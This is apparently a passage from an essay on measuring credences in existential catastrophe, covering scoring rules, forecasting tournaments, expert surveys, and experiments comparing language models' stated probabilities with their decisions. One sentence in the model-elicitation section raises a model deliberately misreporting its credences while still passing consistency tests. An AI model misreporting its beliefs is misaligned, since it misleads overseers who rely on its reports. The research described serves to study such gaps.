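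The method assumes that Lena maximises expected utility, that the sellers will pay, and that extinction cannot come before the early date. It also assumes that $100 in 2028 is worth as much to her whether or not the warning event has happened, and that the same is true of $100 in 2035 if she survives. The assumption about 2028 is doubtful, because a person who has just seen a frightening warning event might want to spend more immediately or leave the city. If a dollar were 1.5 times as valuable to her after the warning event, her early price of $50 would imply a credence of only 0.4. The early and late figures would then be equal, and the method would no longer give a bound.

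### Paying to reduce the risk

People might also reveal their credence in catastrophe by what they would pay to make it less likely. In the calculation about devices that would stop doom, W stood for the difference in value to Lena between a future without doom and one with it, measured in dollars. For a measure that lowers the probability of extinction from p to p − d, her highest price k satisfies

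(1 − p + d) × k = d × W

if she has no use for money after extinction. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to lower the probability by one percentage point. If her credence in extinction is 0.25, W is $760,000. If it is 0.90, W is $110,000. The same price fits both.

Many real measures have an unknown effect on the probability of catastrophe, and people may judge that effect as a fraction of the risk. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to halve the risk. She might have a credence of 0.02 and a W of $99,000, or a credence of 0.20 and a W of $9,000. An observer could try to estimate W from what she pays for safer cars or smoke alarms. But those reduce the risk of her own death, whereas extinction would also kill her children and everyone else, which may matter to her a great deal or hardly at all.

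Choices about whether to develop a dangerous technology raise the same difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and finds the answer extremely sensitive to their aversion to risk. Suppose, for example, that AI would either multiply consumption by ten or kill everyone, and that being alive at today's level of consumption is worth 5 units of utility. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise adds about 2.3 units, so a person should accept any risk below 2.3 / 7.3, or 0.32. If she is more risk-averse and her utility levels off as she gets richer, the rise might add only 0.9 units, and she should accept no risk above 0.15. Two people who differed in this way would disagree about whether to build the system even if both gave catastrophe a credence of 0.20.

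## Scoring rules and expert surveys on extinction

Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities outright and pay them more the more accurate their answers turn out to be. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports q for an event incurs a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it does not. If her credence in the event is p, she expects a penalty of

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

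Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. She therefore does best by reporting her true credence, so the rule is proper. Suppose Lena's credence in a recession is 0.25 and money would keep its value in a recession. She expects a penalty of 0.19 if she reports 0.25, 0.21 if she reports 0.10 and 0.25 if she reports 0. Forecasters call the average of these penalties over many questions a Brier score. The logarithmic rule, a common alternative, is also proper. It sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

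Both rules work only if someone applies the penalty whatever happens. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast when it comes true. The first term on the left drops out, and the forecaster expects a penalty of only

(1 − p) × q²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability q is 0, for every credence p below 1. Lena, whose credence in extinction is 0.25, should therefore report 0, and so should someone whose credence is 0.90. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw. If Lena has to give probabilities for growth, stagnation and extinction together, her best report is 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the same numbers that Savage's method infers from her bets. Because only survivors are scored, both rules reward forecasters for reporting their credences conditional on survival.

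An organiser could fix the rule by paying in advance, as in a prepaid bet. Suppose the forecaster receives 2q − q² now and repays 2q if the world survives. She expects to gain 2pq − q², which is largest when her report q equals her credence p. But this assumes that she will repay, and that a dollar later is worth as much to her as a dollar now. If forecasters discount the future at 5 per cent a year and repay after four years, Lena will report 0.38 instead of 0.25, and someone who thinks extinction impossible will report 0.18.

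### Paying for agreement with other forecasters

Another approach is to score forecasts against other forecasts, so that prizes can be paid without waiting to see whether extinction occurs. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. The value of money after a catastrophe no longer matters, but the prize now rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers. If Lena's credence in extinction is 0.25 and she expects the other group's median to be 0.03, she should answer 0.03.

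Karger and colleagues argue that this gap will close if forecasters expect one another to be competent and conscientious. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize for all three if their answers match. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, none of them gains by changing theirs alone, so any of these answers is stable. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that at least one of the three always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. People who still disagree about AI after years of studying it have little reason to expect such agreement.

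A more general version of their model includes forecasters who also care about the truth. These forecasters report a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. The two are equal in the model, because nobody starts with an opinion and everyone receives one unbiased piece of evidence. But Lena's own estimate is 0.25, and she expects others to answer 0.03. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report about 0.05. A bigger prize might make her work harder, but it would also move her report further from her credence.

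Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it unless she expects the other group to have found it too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the whole team has only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing it.

They also tested the incentive on 1,284 online participants, who forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate. A control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the control group. The group rewarded for accuracy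 did slightly better on a measure that used each person's full range of answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel's forecasts instead of one another's. A careful person could also get close to the answers by looking things up.

The same survey of methods classifies reciprocal scoring as a group form of output agreement, which pays people for giving similar answers. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) notes that output agreement elicits only common knowledge, not what each person believes.

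Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is meant to elicit respondents' own opinions. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and she scores higher if her answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents put the risk of extinction above one in ten, but the typical prediction was that 20 per cent would. The answer "above" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and "below" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. An honest answer has the highest expected score if respondents share the same starting assumptions and each treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view then expects the group to underestimate how common it is. The incentive disappears once everyone has seen the results of an earlier survey and can predict the shares correctly, because no answer will then be more common than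 predicted.

Choice-matching is a related method that groups respondents by their answers. It pays each respondent partly according to how well the people who gave the same answer predicted everyone's answers, so she has a reason to join the group whose outlook she shares. It too assumes that respondents have a common prior.

In the self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose, forecasters report one at a time and can see all the earlier reports. After each report, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The organiser then treats the final forecast as the truth and pays each earlier forecaster for how much she moved the market towards it, except that the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. If Lena moves the market from 0.05 to 0.10 under the logarithmic rule, she gains 0.036 when the final forecast is 0.12 and loses 0.017 when it is 0.05.

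The final forecaster's report can replace the true outcome because she has seen the most evidence. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if all the forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior probabilities, and know this about one another. Their pieces of evidence must also be independent given the true outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions. But an ordinary market will eventually pay a lone dissenter who is right about an election. If Lena expects later forecasters to dismiss her evidence on extinction, a self-resolving market gives her a reason not to move the price.

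### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Reciprocal scoring has been tried on extinction in one large study. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast nuclear, biological and AI risks. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes how they worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for written arguments as well as for forecasts. For dates after 2030, each participant gave her own forecast and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Her reciprocal score depended on her predictions about the two groups, so her own forecast for 2100 was closer to a survey answer than to a bet.

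The table gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
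| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organisers can score forecasts of extinction by 2030 against events only if humanity survives, so a forecast of zero would get the best score. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million may be sincere, but the incentive would have favoured a very low number whatever they believed.

A survey after the tournament also asked about extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human labour cheaply, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1 per cent by 2100, compared with 0.225 per cent for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' medians were 6 per cent with the assumption and 2 per cent without it. If one person held both of the superforecasters' figures, that person's credence in such AI by 2070 could be at most about 0.23. For the experts' figures, the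 limit would be about 0.33. Group medians need not obey these limits, and the definitions of extinction differed slightly. Still, the figures suggest that both groups had low absolute credences partly because they doubted that the technology would arrive in time.

Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce catastrophic risks. Both groups allotted more to AI than to any other risk, although the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as AI catastrophe. An observer who inferred credences from these hypothetical choices would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters thought AI catastrophe more likely than nuclear catastrophe. The superforecasters may have favored AI because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

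Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when no result is due soon that could embarrass them. This lasting disagreement is also a problem for self-resolving markets. Aumann proved that people with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their credences are common knowledge, so the disagreement suggests that forecasters of AI risk lack a common prior or do not reason as the theorem requires.

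Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggest more mundane explanations. Participants complained of slow written threads, hasty notes and having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower extinction risks themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent. For experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. One interpretation is that good predictors understand their opponents' arguments better. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better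 at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill, because someone who assumes that others think roughly as she does will predict them less well the more extreme her own view is. Consistent with this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

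The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the Institute, reports that experts had given the actual result on one mathematics benchmark a probability of 21.4 per cent, while superforecasters had given it 9.3 per cent. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI, but a forecaster who misjudged a benchmark could still be right about extinction.

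### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

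Both figures are conditional credences, so anyone who quotes the 10 per cent alone leaves out the condition, which is rapid progress. Suppose an expert held both median views and thought the two scenarios were the only possible ones. If her credence in rapid progress were 0.3, her absolute credence in the catastrophe would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 per cent. With a credence of 0.7 in rapid progress, it would be 7.6 per cent.

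The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. Here the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. Enough people should survive such an event to score the forecasts.

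The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected 2,778 replies in 2023. In one version of its main question on extinction, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority gave very high figures. The answers are hard to compare with the tournament's because the question also covers futures in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control.

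The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard, who were asked an adapted version of the question before a discussion of the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

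Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 survey too. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, 15 per cent of those invited took part, and about 95 per cent of those who began reached the end. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

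### Statements without stakes

Almost all of these figures are probabilities that people stated, rather than ones inferred from their choices. Lena can answer 0.25 in a survey even though she would pay nothing for a ticket on extinction, so surveys avoid the problem that choices reflect both beliefs and values. But an observer has to trust that she has thought about the question and answered honestly. The 2023 survey paid researchers for taking part but not for accuracy. In the experiment on reciprocal scoring, people with no incentive to be accurate made larger errors, even though they were forecasting things they could have looked up.

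When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. In a discussion of the results, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to small probabilities were probably less affected by the format. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could turn 2 per cent into one in 50,000. Nobody in the exchange cited a test of the effect on either group.

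Public figures also have reputations to consider. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people took this as a blunder and others as marketing before the company's share sale. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has given 25 per cent to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Stating such a figure may win someone attention or lose them a job, but neither incentive rewards accuracy. Coxon's resignation was a real choice, but someone might resign either because he thinks disaster is likely or because he refuses to contribute to even a small chance of it.

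### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. Their objection would apply even if a survey recorded everyone's credences perfectly, because people can sincerely hold credences that are only guesses. Baccelli's surgeon is worth consulting about an operation because he has seen how similar ones went, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the probability of extinction from AI.

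They consider three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do with accidents, but no past event closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but no theory of that kind covers technology and governance. The third is to cite the forecaster's track record, but they argue that a record on ordinary questions shows almost nothing about the forecaster's accuracy on very small probabilities.

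To show this, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters' reports differ on only one question in a hundred, and the excess penalty on that question is at most 0.0001 under the quadratic rule. It would take about a trillion questions under the quadratic rule, or a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

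These enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a tester used only events that one forecaster puts at 1 per cent and the other at one in a million. If the first were right, the chance that none would occur in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a few hundred questions could expose a large overestimate. The problem about past cases is harder, because someone who proved reliable about rare floods and plane crashes might still have no special insight into AI.

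Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate can signal membership of the AI safety community. They add that the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to lean towards the top of her range. After extinction, however, nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore report zero, so any upward pressure must come from habits formed on other questions.

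In a footnote they raise a subtler doubt about what a scoring rule elicits. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.9 chance to the risk being 0.1 per cent and a 0.1 chance to its being 20 per cent. A proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, about 2.1 per cent, but they suggest that the median, 0.1 per cent, might better express what she believes. A Bayesian would answer that 2.1 per cent is her credence, since she would use that figure to calculate expected utility. But a policymaker who saw only that number would not know that it came almost entirely from one pessimistic hypothesis.

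They think reciprocal scoring does not solve these problems. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful where there is little evidence to find. The published medians from the 2022 tournament also give future participants an obvious answer to converge on, so forecasters in a later round might agree more without having learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who were among the tournament's organisers, are more hopeful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they recommend combining ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict one another, and argue that even modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, could save many lives.

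The dispute is partly about what a government owes its citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI must justify their probabilities. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that every policy is a bet on the future, including letting a technology proceed. She concedes that researchers' answers are rough and probably unreliable as forecasts, but she prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Sincere answers are also enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, even if the forecasts are wrong.

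Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader objected that if the probabilities are so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the danger, and asked whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. When no affordable policy does well in both cases, a government has to decide how much weight to give each, which means assigning them probabilities, explicitly or not.

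## Eliciting credences from language models

Governments can also put questions about risk to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written prompts. In some ways, measuring a model's credences should be easier than measuring Lena's. An observer can give it the same case hundreds of times, each time in a fresh context with no record of its earlier answers. Some participants in the experiments by Blanco and colleagues used their stated beliefs to insure their other choices. A model that reports a probability in one context and makes a decision in another cannot do this. The observer can also set the payoffs, for instance by writing in the prompt that the model loses 1 point for a false alarm and 5 for a missed illness.

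But nobody knows whether the model values the points. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that studies of people typically assume people prefer more money to less, and that a similar assumption about a model is hard to justify. A model might pursue points because the prompt tells it to, or it might ignore them and follow a habit from its training, such as caution about medical questions. An observer can still test whether the model's reports and decisions are consistent with each other without knowing the model's preferences.

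### Reports and decisions about patients

Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. They used 200 cases in each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in young children, and crying in young children. In one context, the model reported the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

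The first test checks whether the model's report contains everything its decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the condition in half of them. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the model's decisions contain information that its reports leave out. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed this test, though the failures were mostly small in the strongest models. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 4.9 per cent on average, compared with 15.2 per cent for Llama. The reduction for GPT-5 was larger on heart disease, at 9.9 per cent.

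The second test is whether the model shifts towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill as the reported probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one, Llama's decisions about fever, clearly failed.

Both tests assume only that the model's utilities do not change from patient to patient and that it tends to choose acts with higher expected utility. They assume nothing about how bad the model considers a missed illness. Yamin and colleagues prove that together the tests capture everything such data can show about a report without further assumptions about utility. If a model passes both, a nearly rational agent with the reported credences could have made the same decisions, but the model might still be misreporting on purpose.

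The tests also do not determine the level of the credences. With only two states, ill and well, the tests depend only on the ranking of the reports. If a model passed both tests and we replaced its reports of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, it would still pass.

### Bets against stated beliefs

Bets are a more demanding comparison because the right bet depends on the size of the credence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, $100 of imaginary capital and told them to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility function. In a practice round with a fair coin, the market probability of heads was 0.25 or 0.75, and every model except the small Gemma 2 always bet on the right side.

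The models then bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after their training data ended. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. Each model tended to choose the same side under both utility functions, so the bets were not random.

The models had stated their confidence before they saw the market's probability, and seeing it might have changed their minds. A model that deferred completely to the market would be indifferent between the two sides, so some of the bets on the wrong side may reflect deference. That explanation doesn't fit a second experiment, which had no market and in which the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but for some models and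 some ways of measuring confidence, there was almost no connection between confidence and searching.

Pal and colleagues think their measures of confidence may miss whatever the models act on, and that a model may have no fixed confidence to measure. A model might also know its own uncertainty but fail to use it. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models warned of penalties for wrong answers kept answering when they should have abstained, even though their stated confidence was often a useful guide to their mistakes. These results are a problem for proposals like *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), which treats a model's stake in a made-up prediction market as a signal of its confidence.

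A model's reports could be inaccurate even if its bets agreed with them. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) treats agreement and accuracy separately, since a model can act exactly as its stated probability of 0.9 requires and be right only half the time.

### One credence behind sixteen answers

People also give slightly inconsistent answers, and we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore ask how well a single number can predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

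For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, in numbers or on a five-step scale. In one, it made an ordinary decision, such as whether to test the patient. In the other 12, it made a decision after being told a probability above which to act, how bad each of the two possible errors would be, or the payoffs of a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred one credence per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest, assuming that a higher credence always makes action more likely.

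For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The inferred credence also explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. It did much worse for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the question asking for a numerical probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

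These results are more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the models are newer and partly because the standard is different. A model that accepted only bets at better odds than its stated probability justified would do badly in the betting experiment. But a single credence could still predict its bets, because Smolin and Wilder estimate separately how high the credence must be before the model accepts each kind of offer.

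They also asked whether a credence belongs to a model or to a particular conversation. Two models reasoned about each case five times, and the experimenters asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between rounds. Using a fresh context for each question prevents one answer from influencing another, but if the model reasons its way to 0.20 in one context and 0.40 in the next, a report from the first and a decision from the second do not express the same credence.

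### Multiplying the odds by a constant

Suppose an observer sees only a model's decisions, and the model maximises expected utility exactly. Let p be its credence that a patient is ill, and let u(a, ill) and u(a, well) be the utilities of act a in the two states. The observer can multiply the model's odds on illness by any positive number k, for every patient, and divide all its utilities in the ill state by k. The new credence is kp / D, where D = kp + 1 − p, and the new expected utility of act a is

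(kp / D) × u(a, ill) / k + ((1 − p) / D) × u(a, well) = (1 / D) × [p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)]

D differs between patients but is the same for every act available for a given patient, so the model makes the same choice in every case.

This is the trade between credence and value that made Ines and Vera indistinguishable, except that the same k must now apply to every patient. In the table, the model weights a missed illness five times as heavily as a false alarm, so it treats patients whose odds of illness are above 1/5. The last two columns describe the same model with k = 3.

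| | Credence | Odds | Odds × 3 | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.10 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Patient B | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Patient C | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Treats if the odds are above | | 1/5 | 3/5 | |

On both descriptions, the model treats B and C but not A, and its odds triple from A to B and again from B to C. An observer can find these ratios by varying the stakes and seeing where the model switches for each patient, provided that a point keeps the same value within each state. The model's choices therefore show how much evidence changes its odds, but not its absolute credences. For example, if B differs from A only in a positive blood test, the observer learns that the test triples the model's odds, but not whether it raises the model's credence from 0.10 to 0.25 or from 0.25 to 0.50.

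Even the ratios can be inferred only if the utilities stay the same from case to case. If the model assigned a lower utility to missing an illness in a child than in an adult, its greater readiness to treat children could be mistaken for a higher credence that they were ill.

The same problem affects attempts to infer a model's preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four models and medical settings to estimate how heavily each model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. They point out that different weights can explain the same choice if the probabilities also differ, so they take the model's reported probability as its credence. Adding random errors to the reports hardly changed their estimates, but random errors mostly cancel out, and a constant factor would not. If a model's true odds were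 always twice its reported odds, an observer who trusted the reports would overestimate the weight it gives a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, by a factor of about two.

### What instructions add

An observer could try to determine a model's absolute credence by telling the model which utilities to use. Smolin and Wilder, for example, wrote in their prompts that a missed case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A model that adopts these utilities should act when its credence is above 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively. If it acts at a ratio of 9 but not at 4, its credence is between 0.10 and 0.20.

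This works only if the model uses the costs as stated. Suppose it always treats a missed case as twice as bad as the prompt specifies. If its credence is 0.06, its odds are about 0.064. Doubling them gives 0.128, so the model acts as if its credence were 0.11. It will act when the stated cost ratio is 9 but not when it is 4, and the observer will wrongly conclude that its credence is above 0.10. The unknown constant is now the factor by which the model's weighting of the costs departs from its instructions.

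Several studies have measured such departures. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models they tested, switched close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models switched at different points depending on whether the prompt described a threshold, a pair of costs or an equivalent bet, and often bet only at a higher credence. Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probabilities to fix the scale of its credences, so agreement with the thresholds shows that the model applies the instructed rule to the probabilities it states. A model that shifted its decisions and its stated probabilities by the same amount would still appear to follow the rule perfectly.

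Yamin and colleagues found that stating the costs in their medical settings usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings. Telling a model a probability also changed the costs its decisions implied, making it less willing to defer, so a prompt that seems to concern only belief can affect preferences too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the preferences inferred from models' choices predicted new choices better than the ones they were told to have.

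Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used invented data for which they could calculate the correct probability. They asked each model for a probability and, separately, for decisions under nine different thresholds. They could compare a model's reported credence with the one its decisions revealed when the model switched from acting to not acting only once across the thresholds. They found that models could generally estimate the probabilities reasonably well but might fail to turn them into decisions that reflected the stakes.

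They also split the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the correct probability is 0.60, the model reports 0.40, and either kind of error loses 1 point. The expected loss is 0.4 points from acting and 0.6 from not acting. If the model does not act, its inaccurate report accounts for the extra expected loss of 0.2 points. If it acts anyway, it avoids the extra loss that following its report would have caused, which suggests that it used a different credence when deciding.

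On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 made no costly errors with medium reasoning effort. With no reasoning it made many, mainly because its decisions did not match the probabilities it reported. When Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, the model reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but only 87 to 90 per cent of the time without it. So some mismatches between reports and decisions are failures to apply the costs.

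Small models have more trouble separating probabilities from stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models 200 cases from areas such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then added payoffs and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, the payoffs shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer.

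The experimenters then trained each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that this probability implied. Among models trained to answer directly, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Three of the six models trained to write out the calculation contradicted themselves in under 2 per cent of cases when the payoffs were described in a familiar way, but they did worse with unfamiliar kinds of payoff. Yamin and colleagues note that this training produces coherence rather than accuracy, because the model learns to keep its first answer whether or not that answer is right.

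### What assumptions about noise add

Real language models do not maximise expected utility exactly. Given the same case many times, a model may treat the patient in some runs and not in others, and how often it does so provides more information than a single choice. To interpret such frequencies, economists often assume the logit model, in which the log odds of choosing one act over another are proportional to the difference in their expected utilities.

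Suppose the model's utility is −1 for a false alarm and −5 for a missed illness, and the constant of proportionality is 1. Its log odds of treating a patient are then 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1. These are −0.4, 0.5 and 2.0 for patients A, B and C, so it treats them in 40, 62 and 88 per cent of runs.

If the observer knows that the evidence triples the odds at each step, he can now reject k = 3. Under that description, the patients' credences are evenly spaced at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the log odds of the choice would rise in equal steps whatever the costs were. Instead, they rise by 0.9 and then by 1.5. Only the original credences fit both these frequencies and the tripling of the odds. If he didn't know how strong the evidence was, he could fit the frequencies equally well with credences of 0.20, 0.275 and 0.40 and different costs.

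The result also depends on the form of the noise. Smolin and Wilder assume that the log odds of acting rise linearly with the log odds of the credence, not with the credence itself. Tripling the odds for every patient then adds the same amount to the log odds of acting in every case, and a change in the constant in that decision's equation can cancel it. On their assumption, choice frequencies cannot reveal the level of the credences, so they need the model's stated probability to supply it.

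If the log odds of treating A, B and C were −1, 0 and 1, an observer who assumed the logit model and knew that the evidence tripled the credence odds each time would infer credences of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Under Smolin and Wilder's assumption, every level of credence would fit. The first observer's figures would therefore come partly from an assumption about randomness. A language model's answers vary because it picks each word partly at random, and this noise may not have the logit form.

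*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about preferences. If an observer assumes only that an agent learns to perform nearly as well as the best fixed strategy, the observer can generally infer only the agent's favourite action in each situation from its behaviour. An observer who assumes logit noise can also estimate how much the agent values the other actions.

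### What models answer about AI catastrophe

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question about extinction and disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

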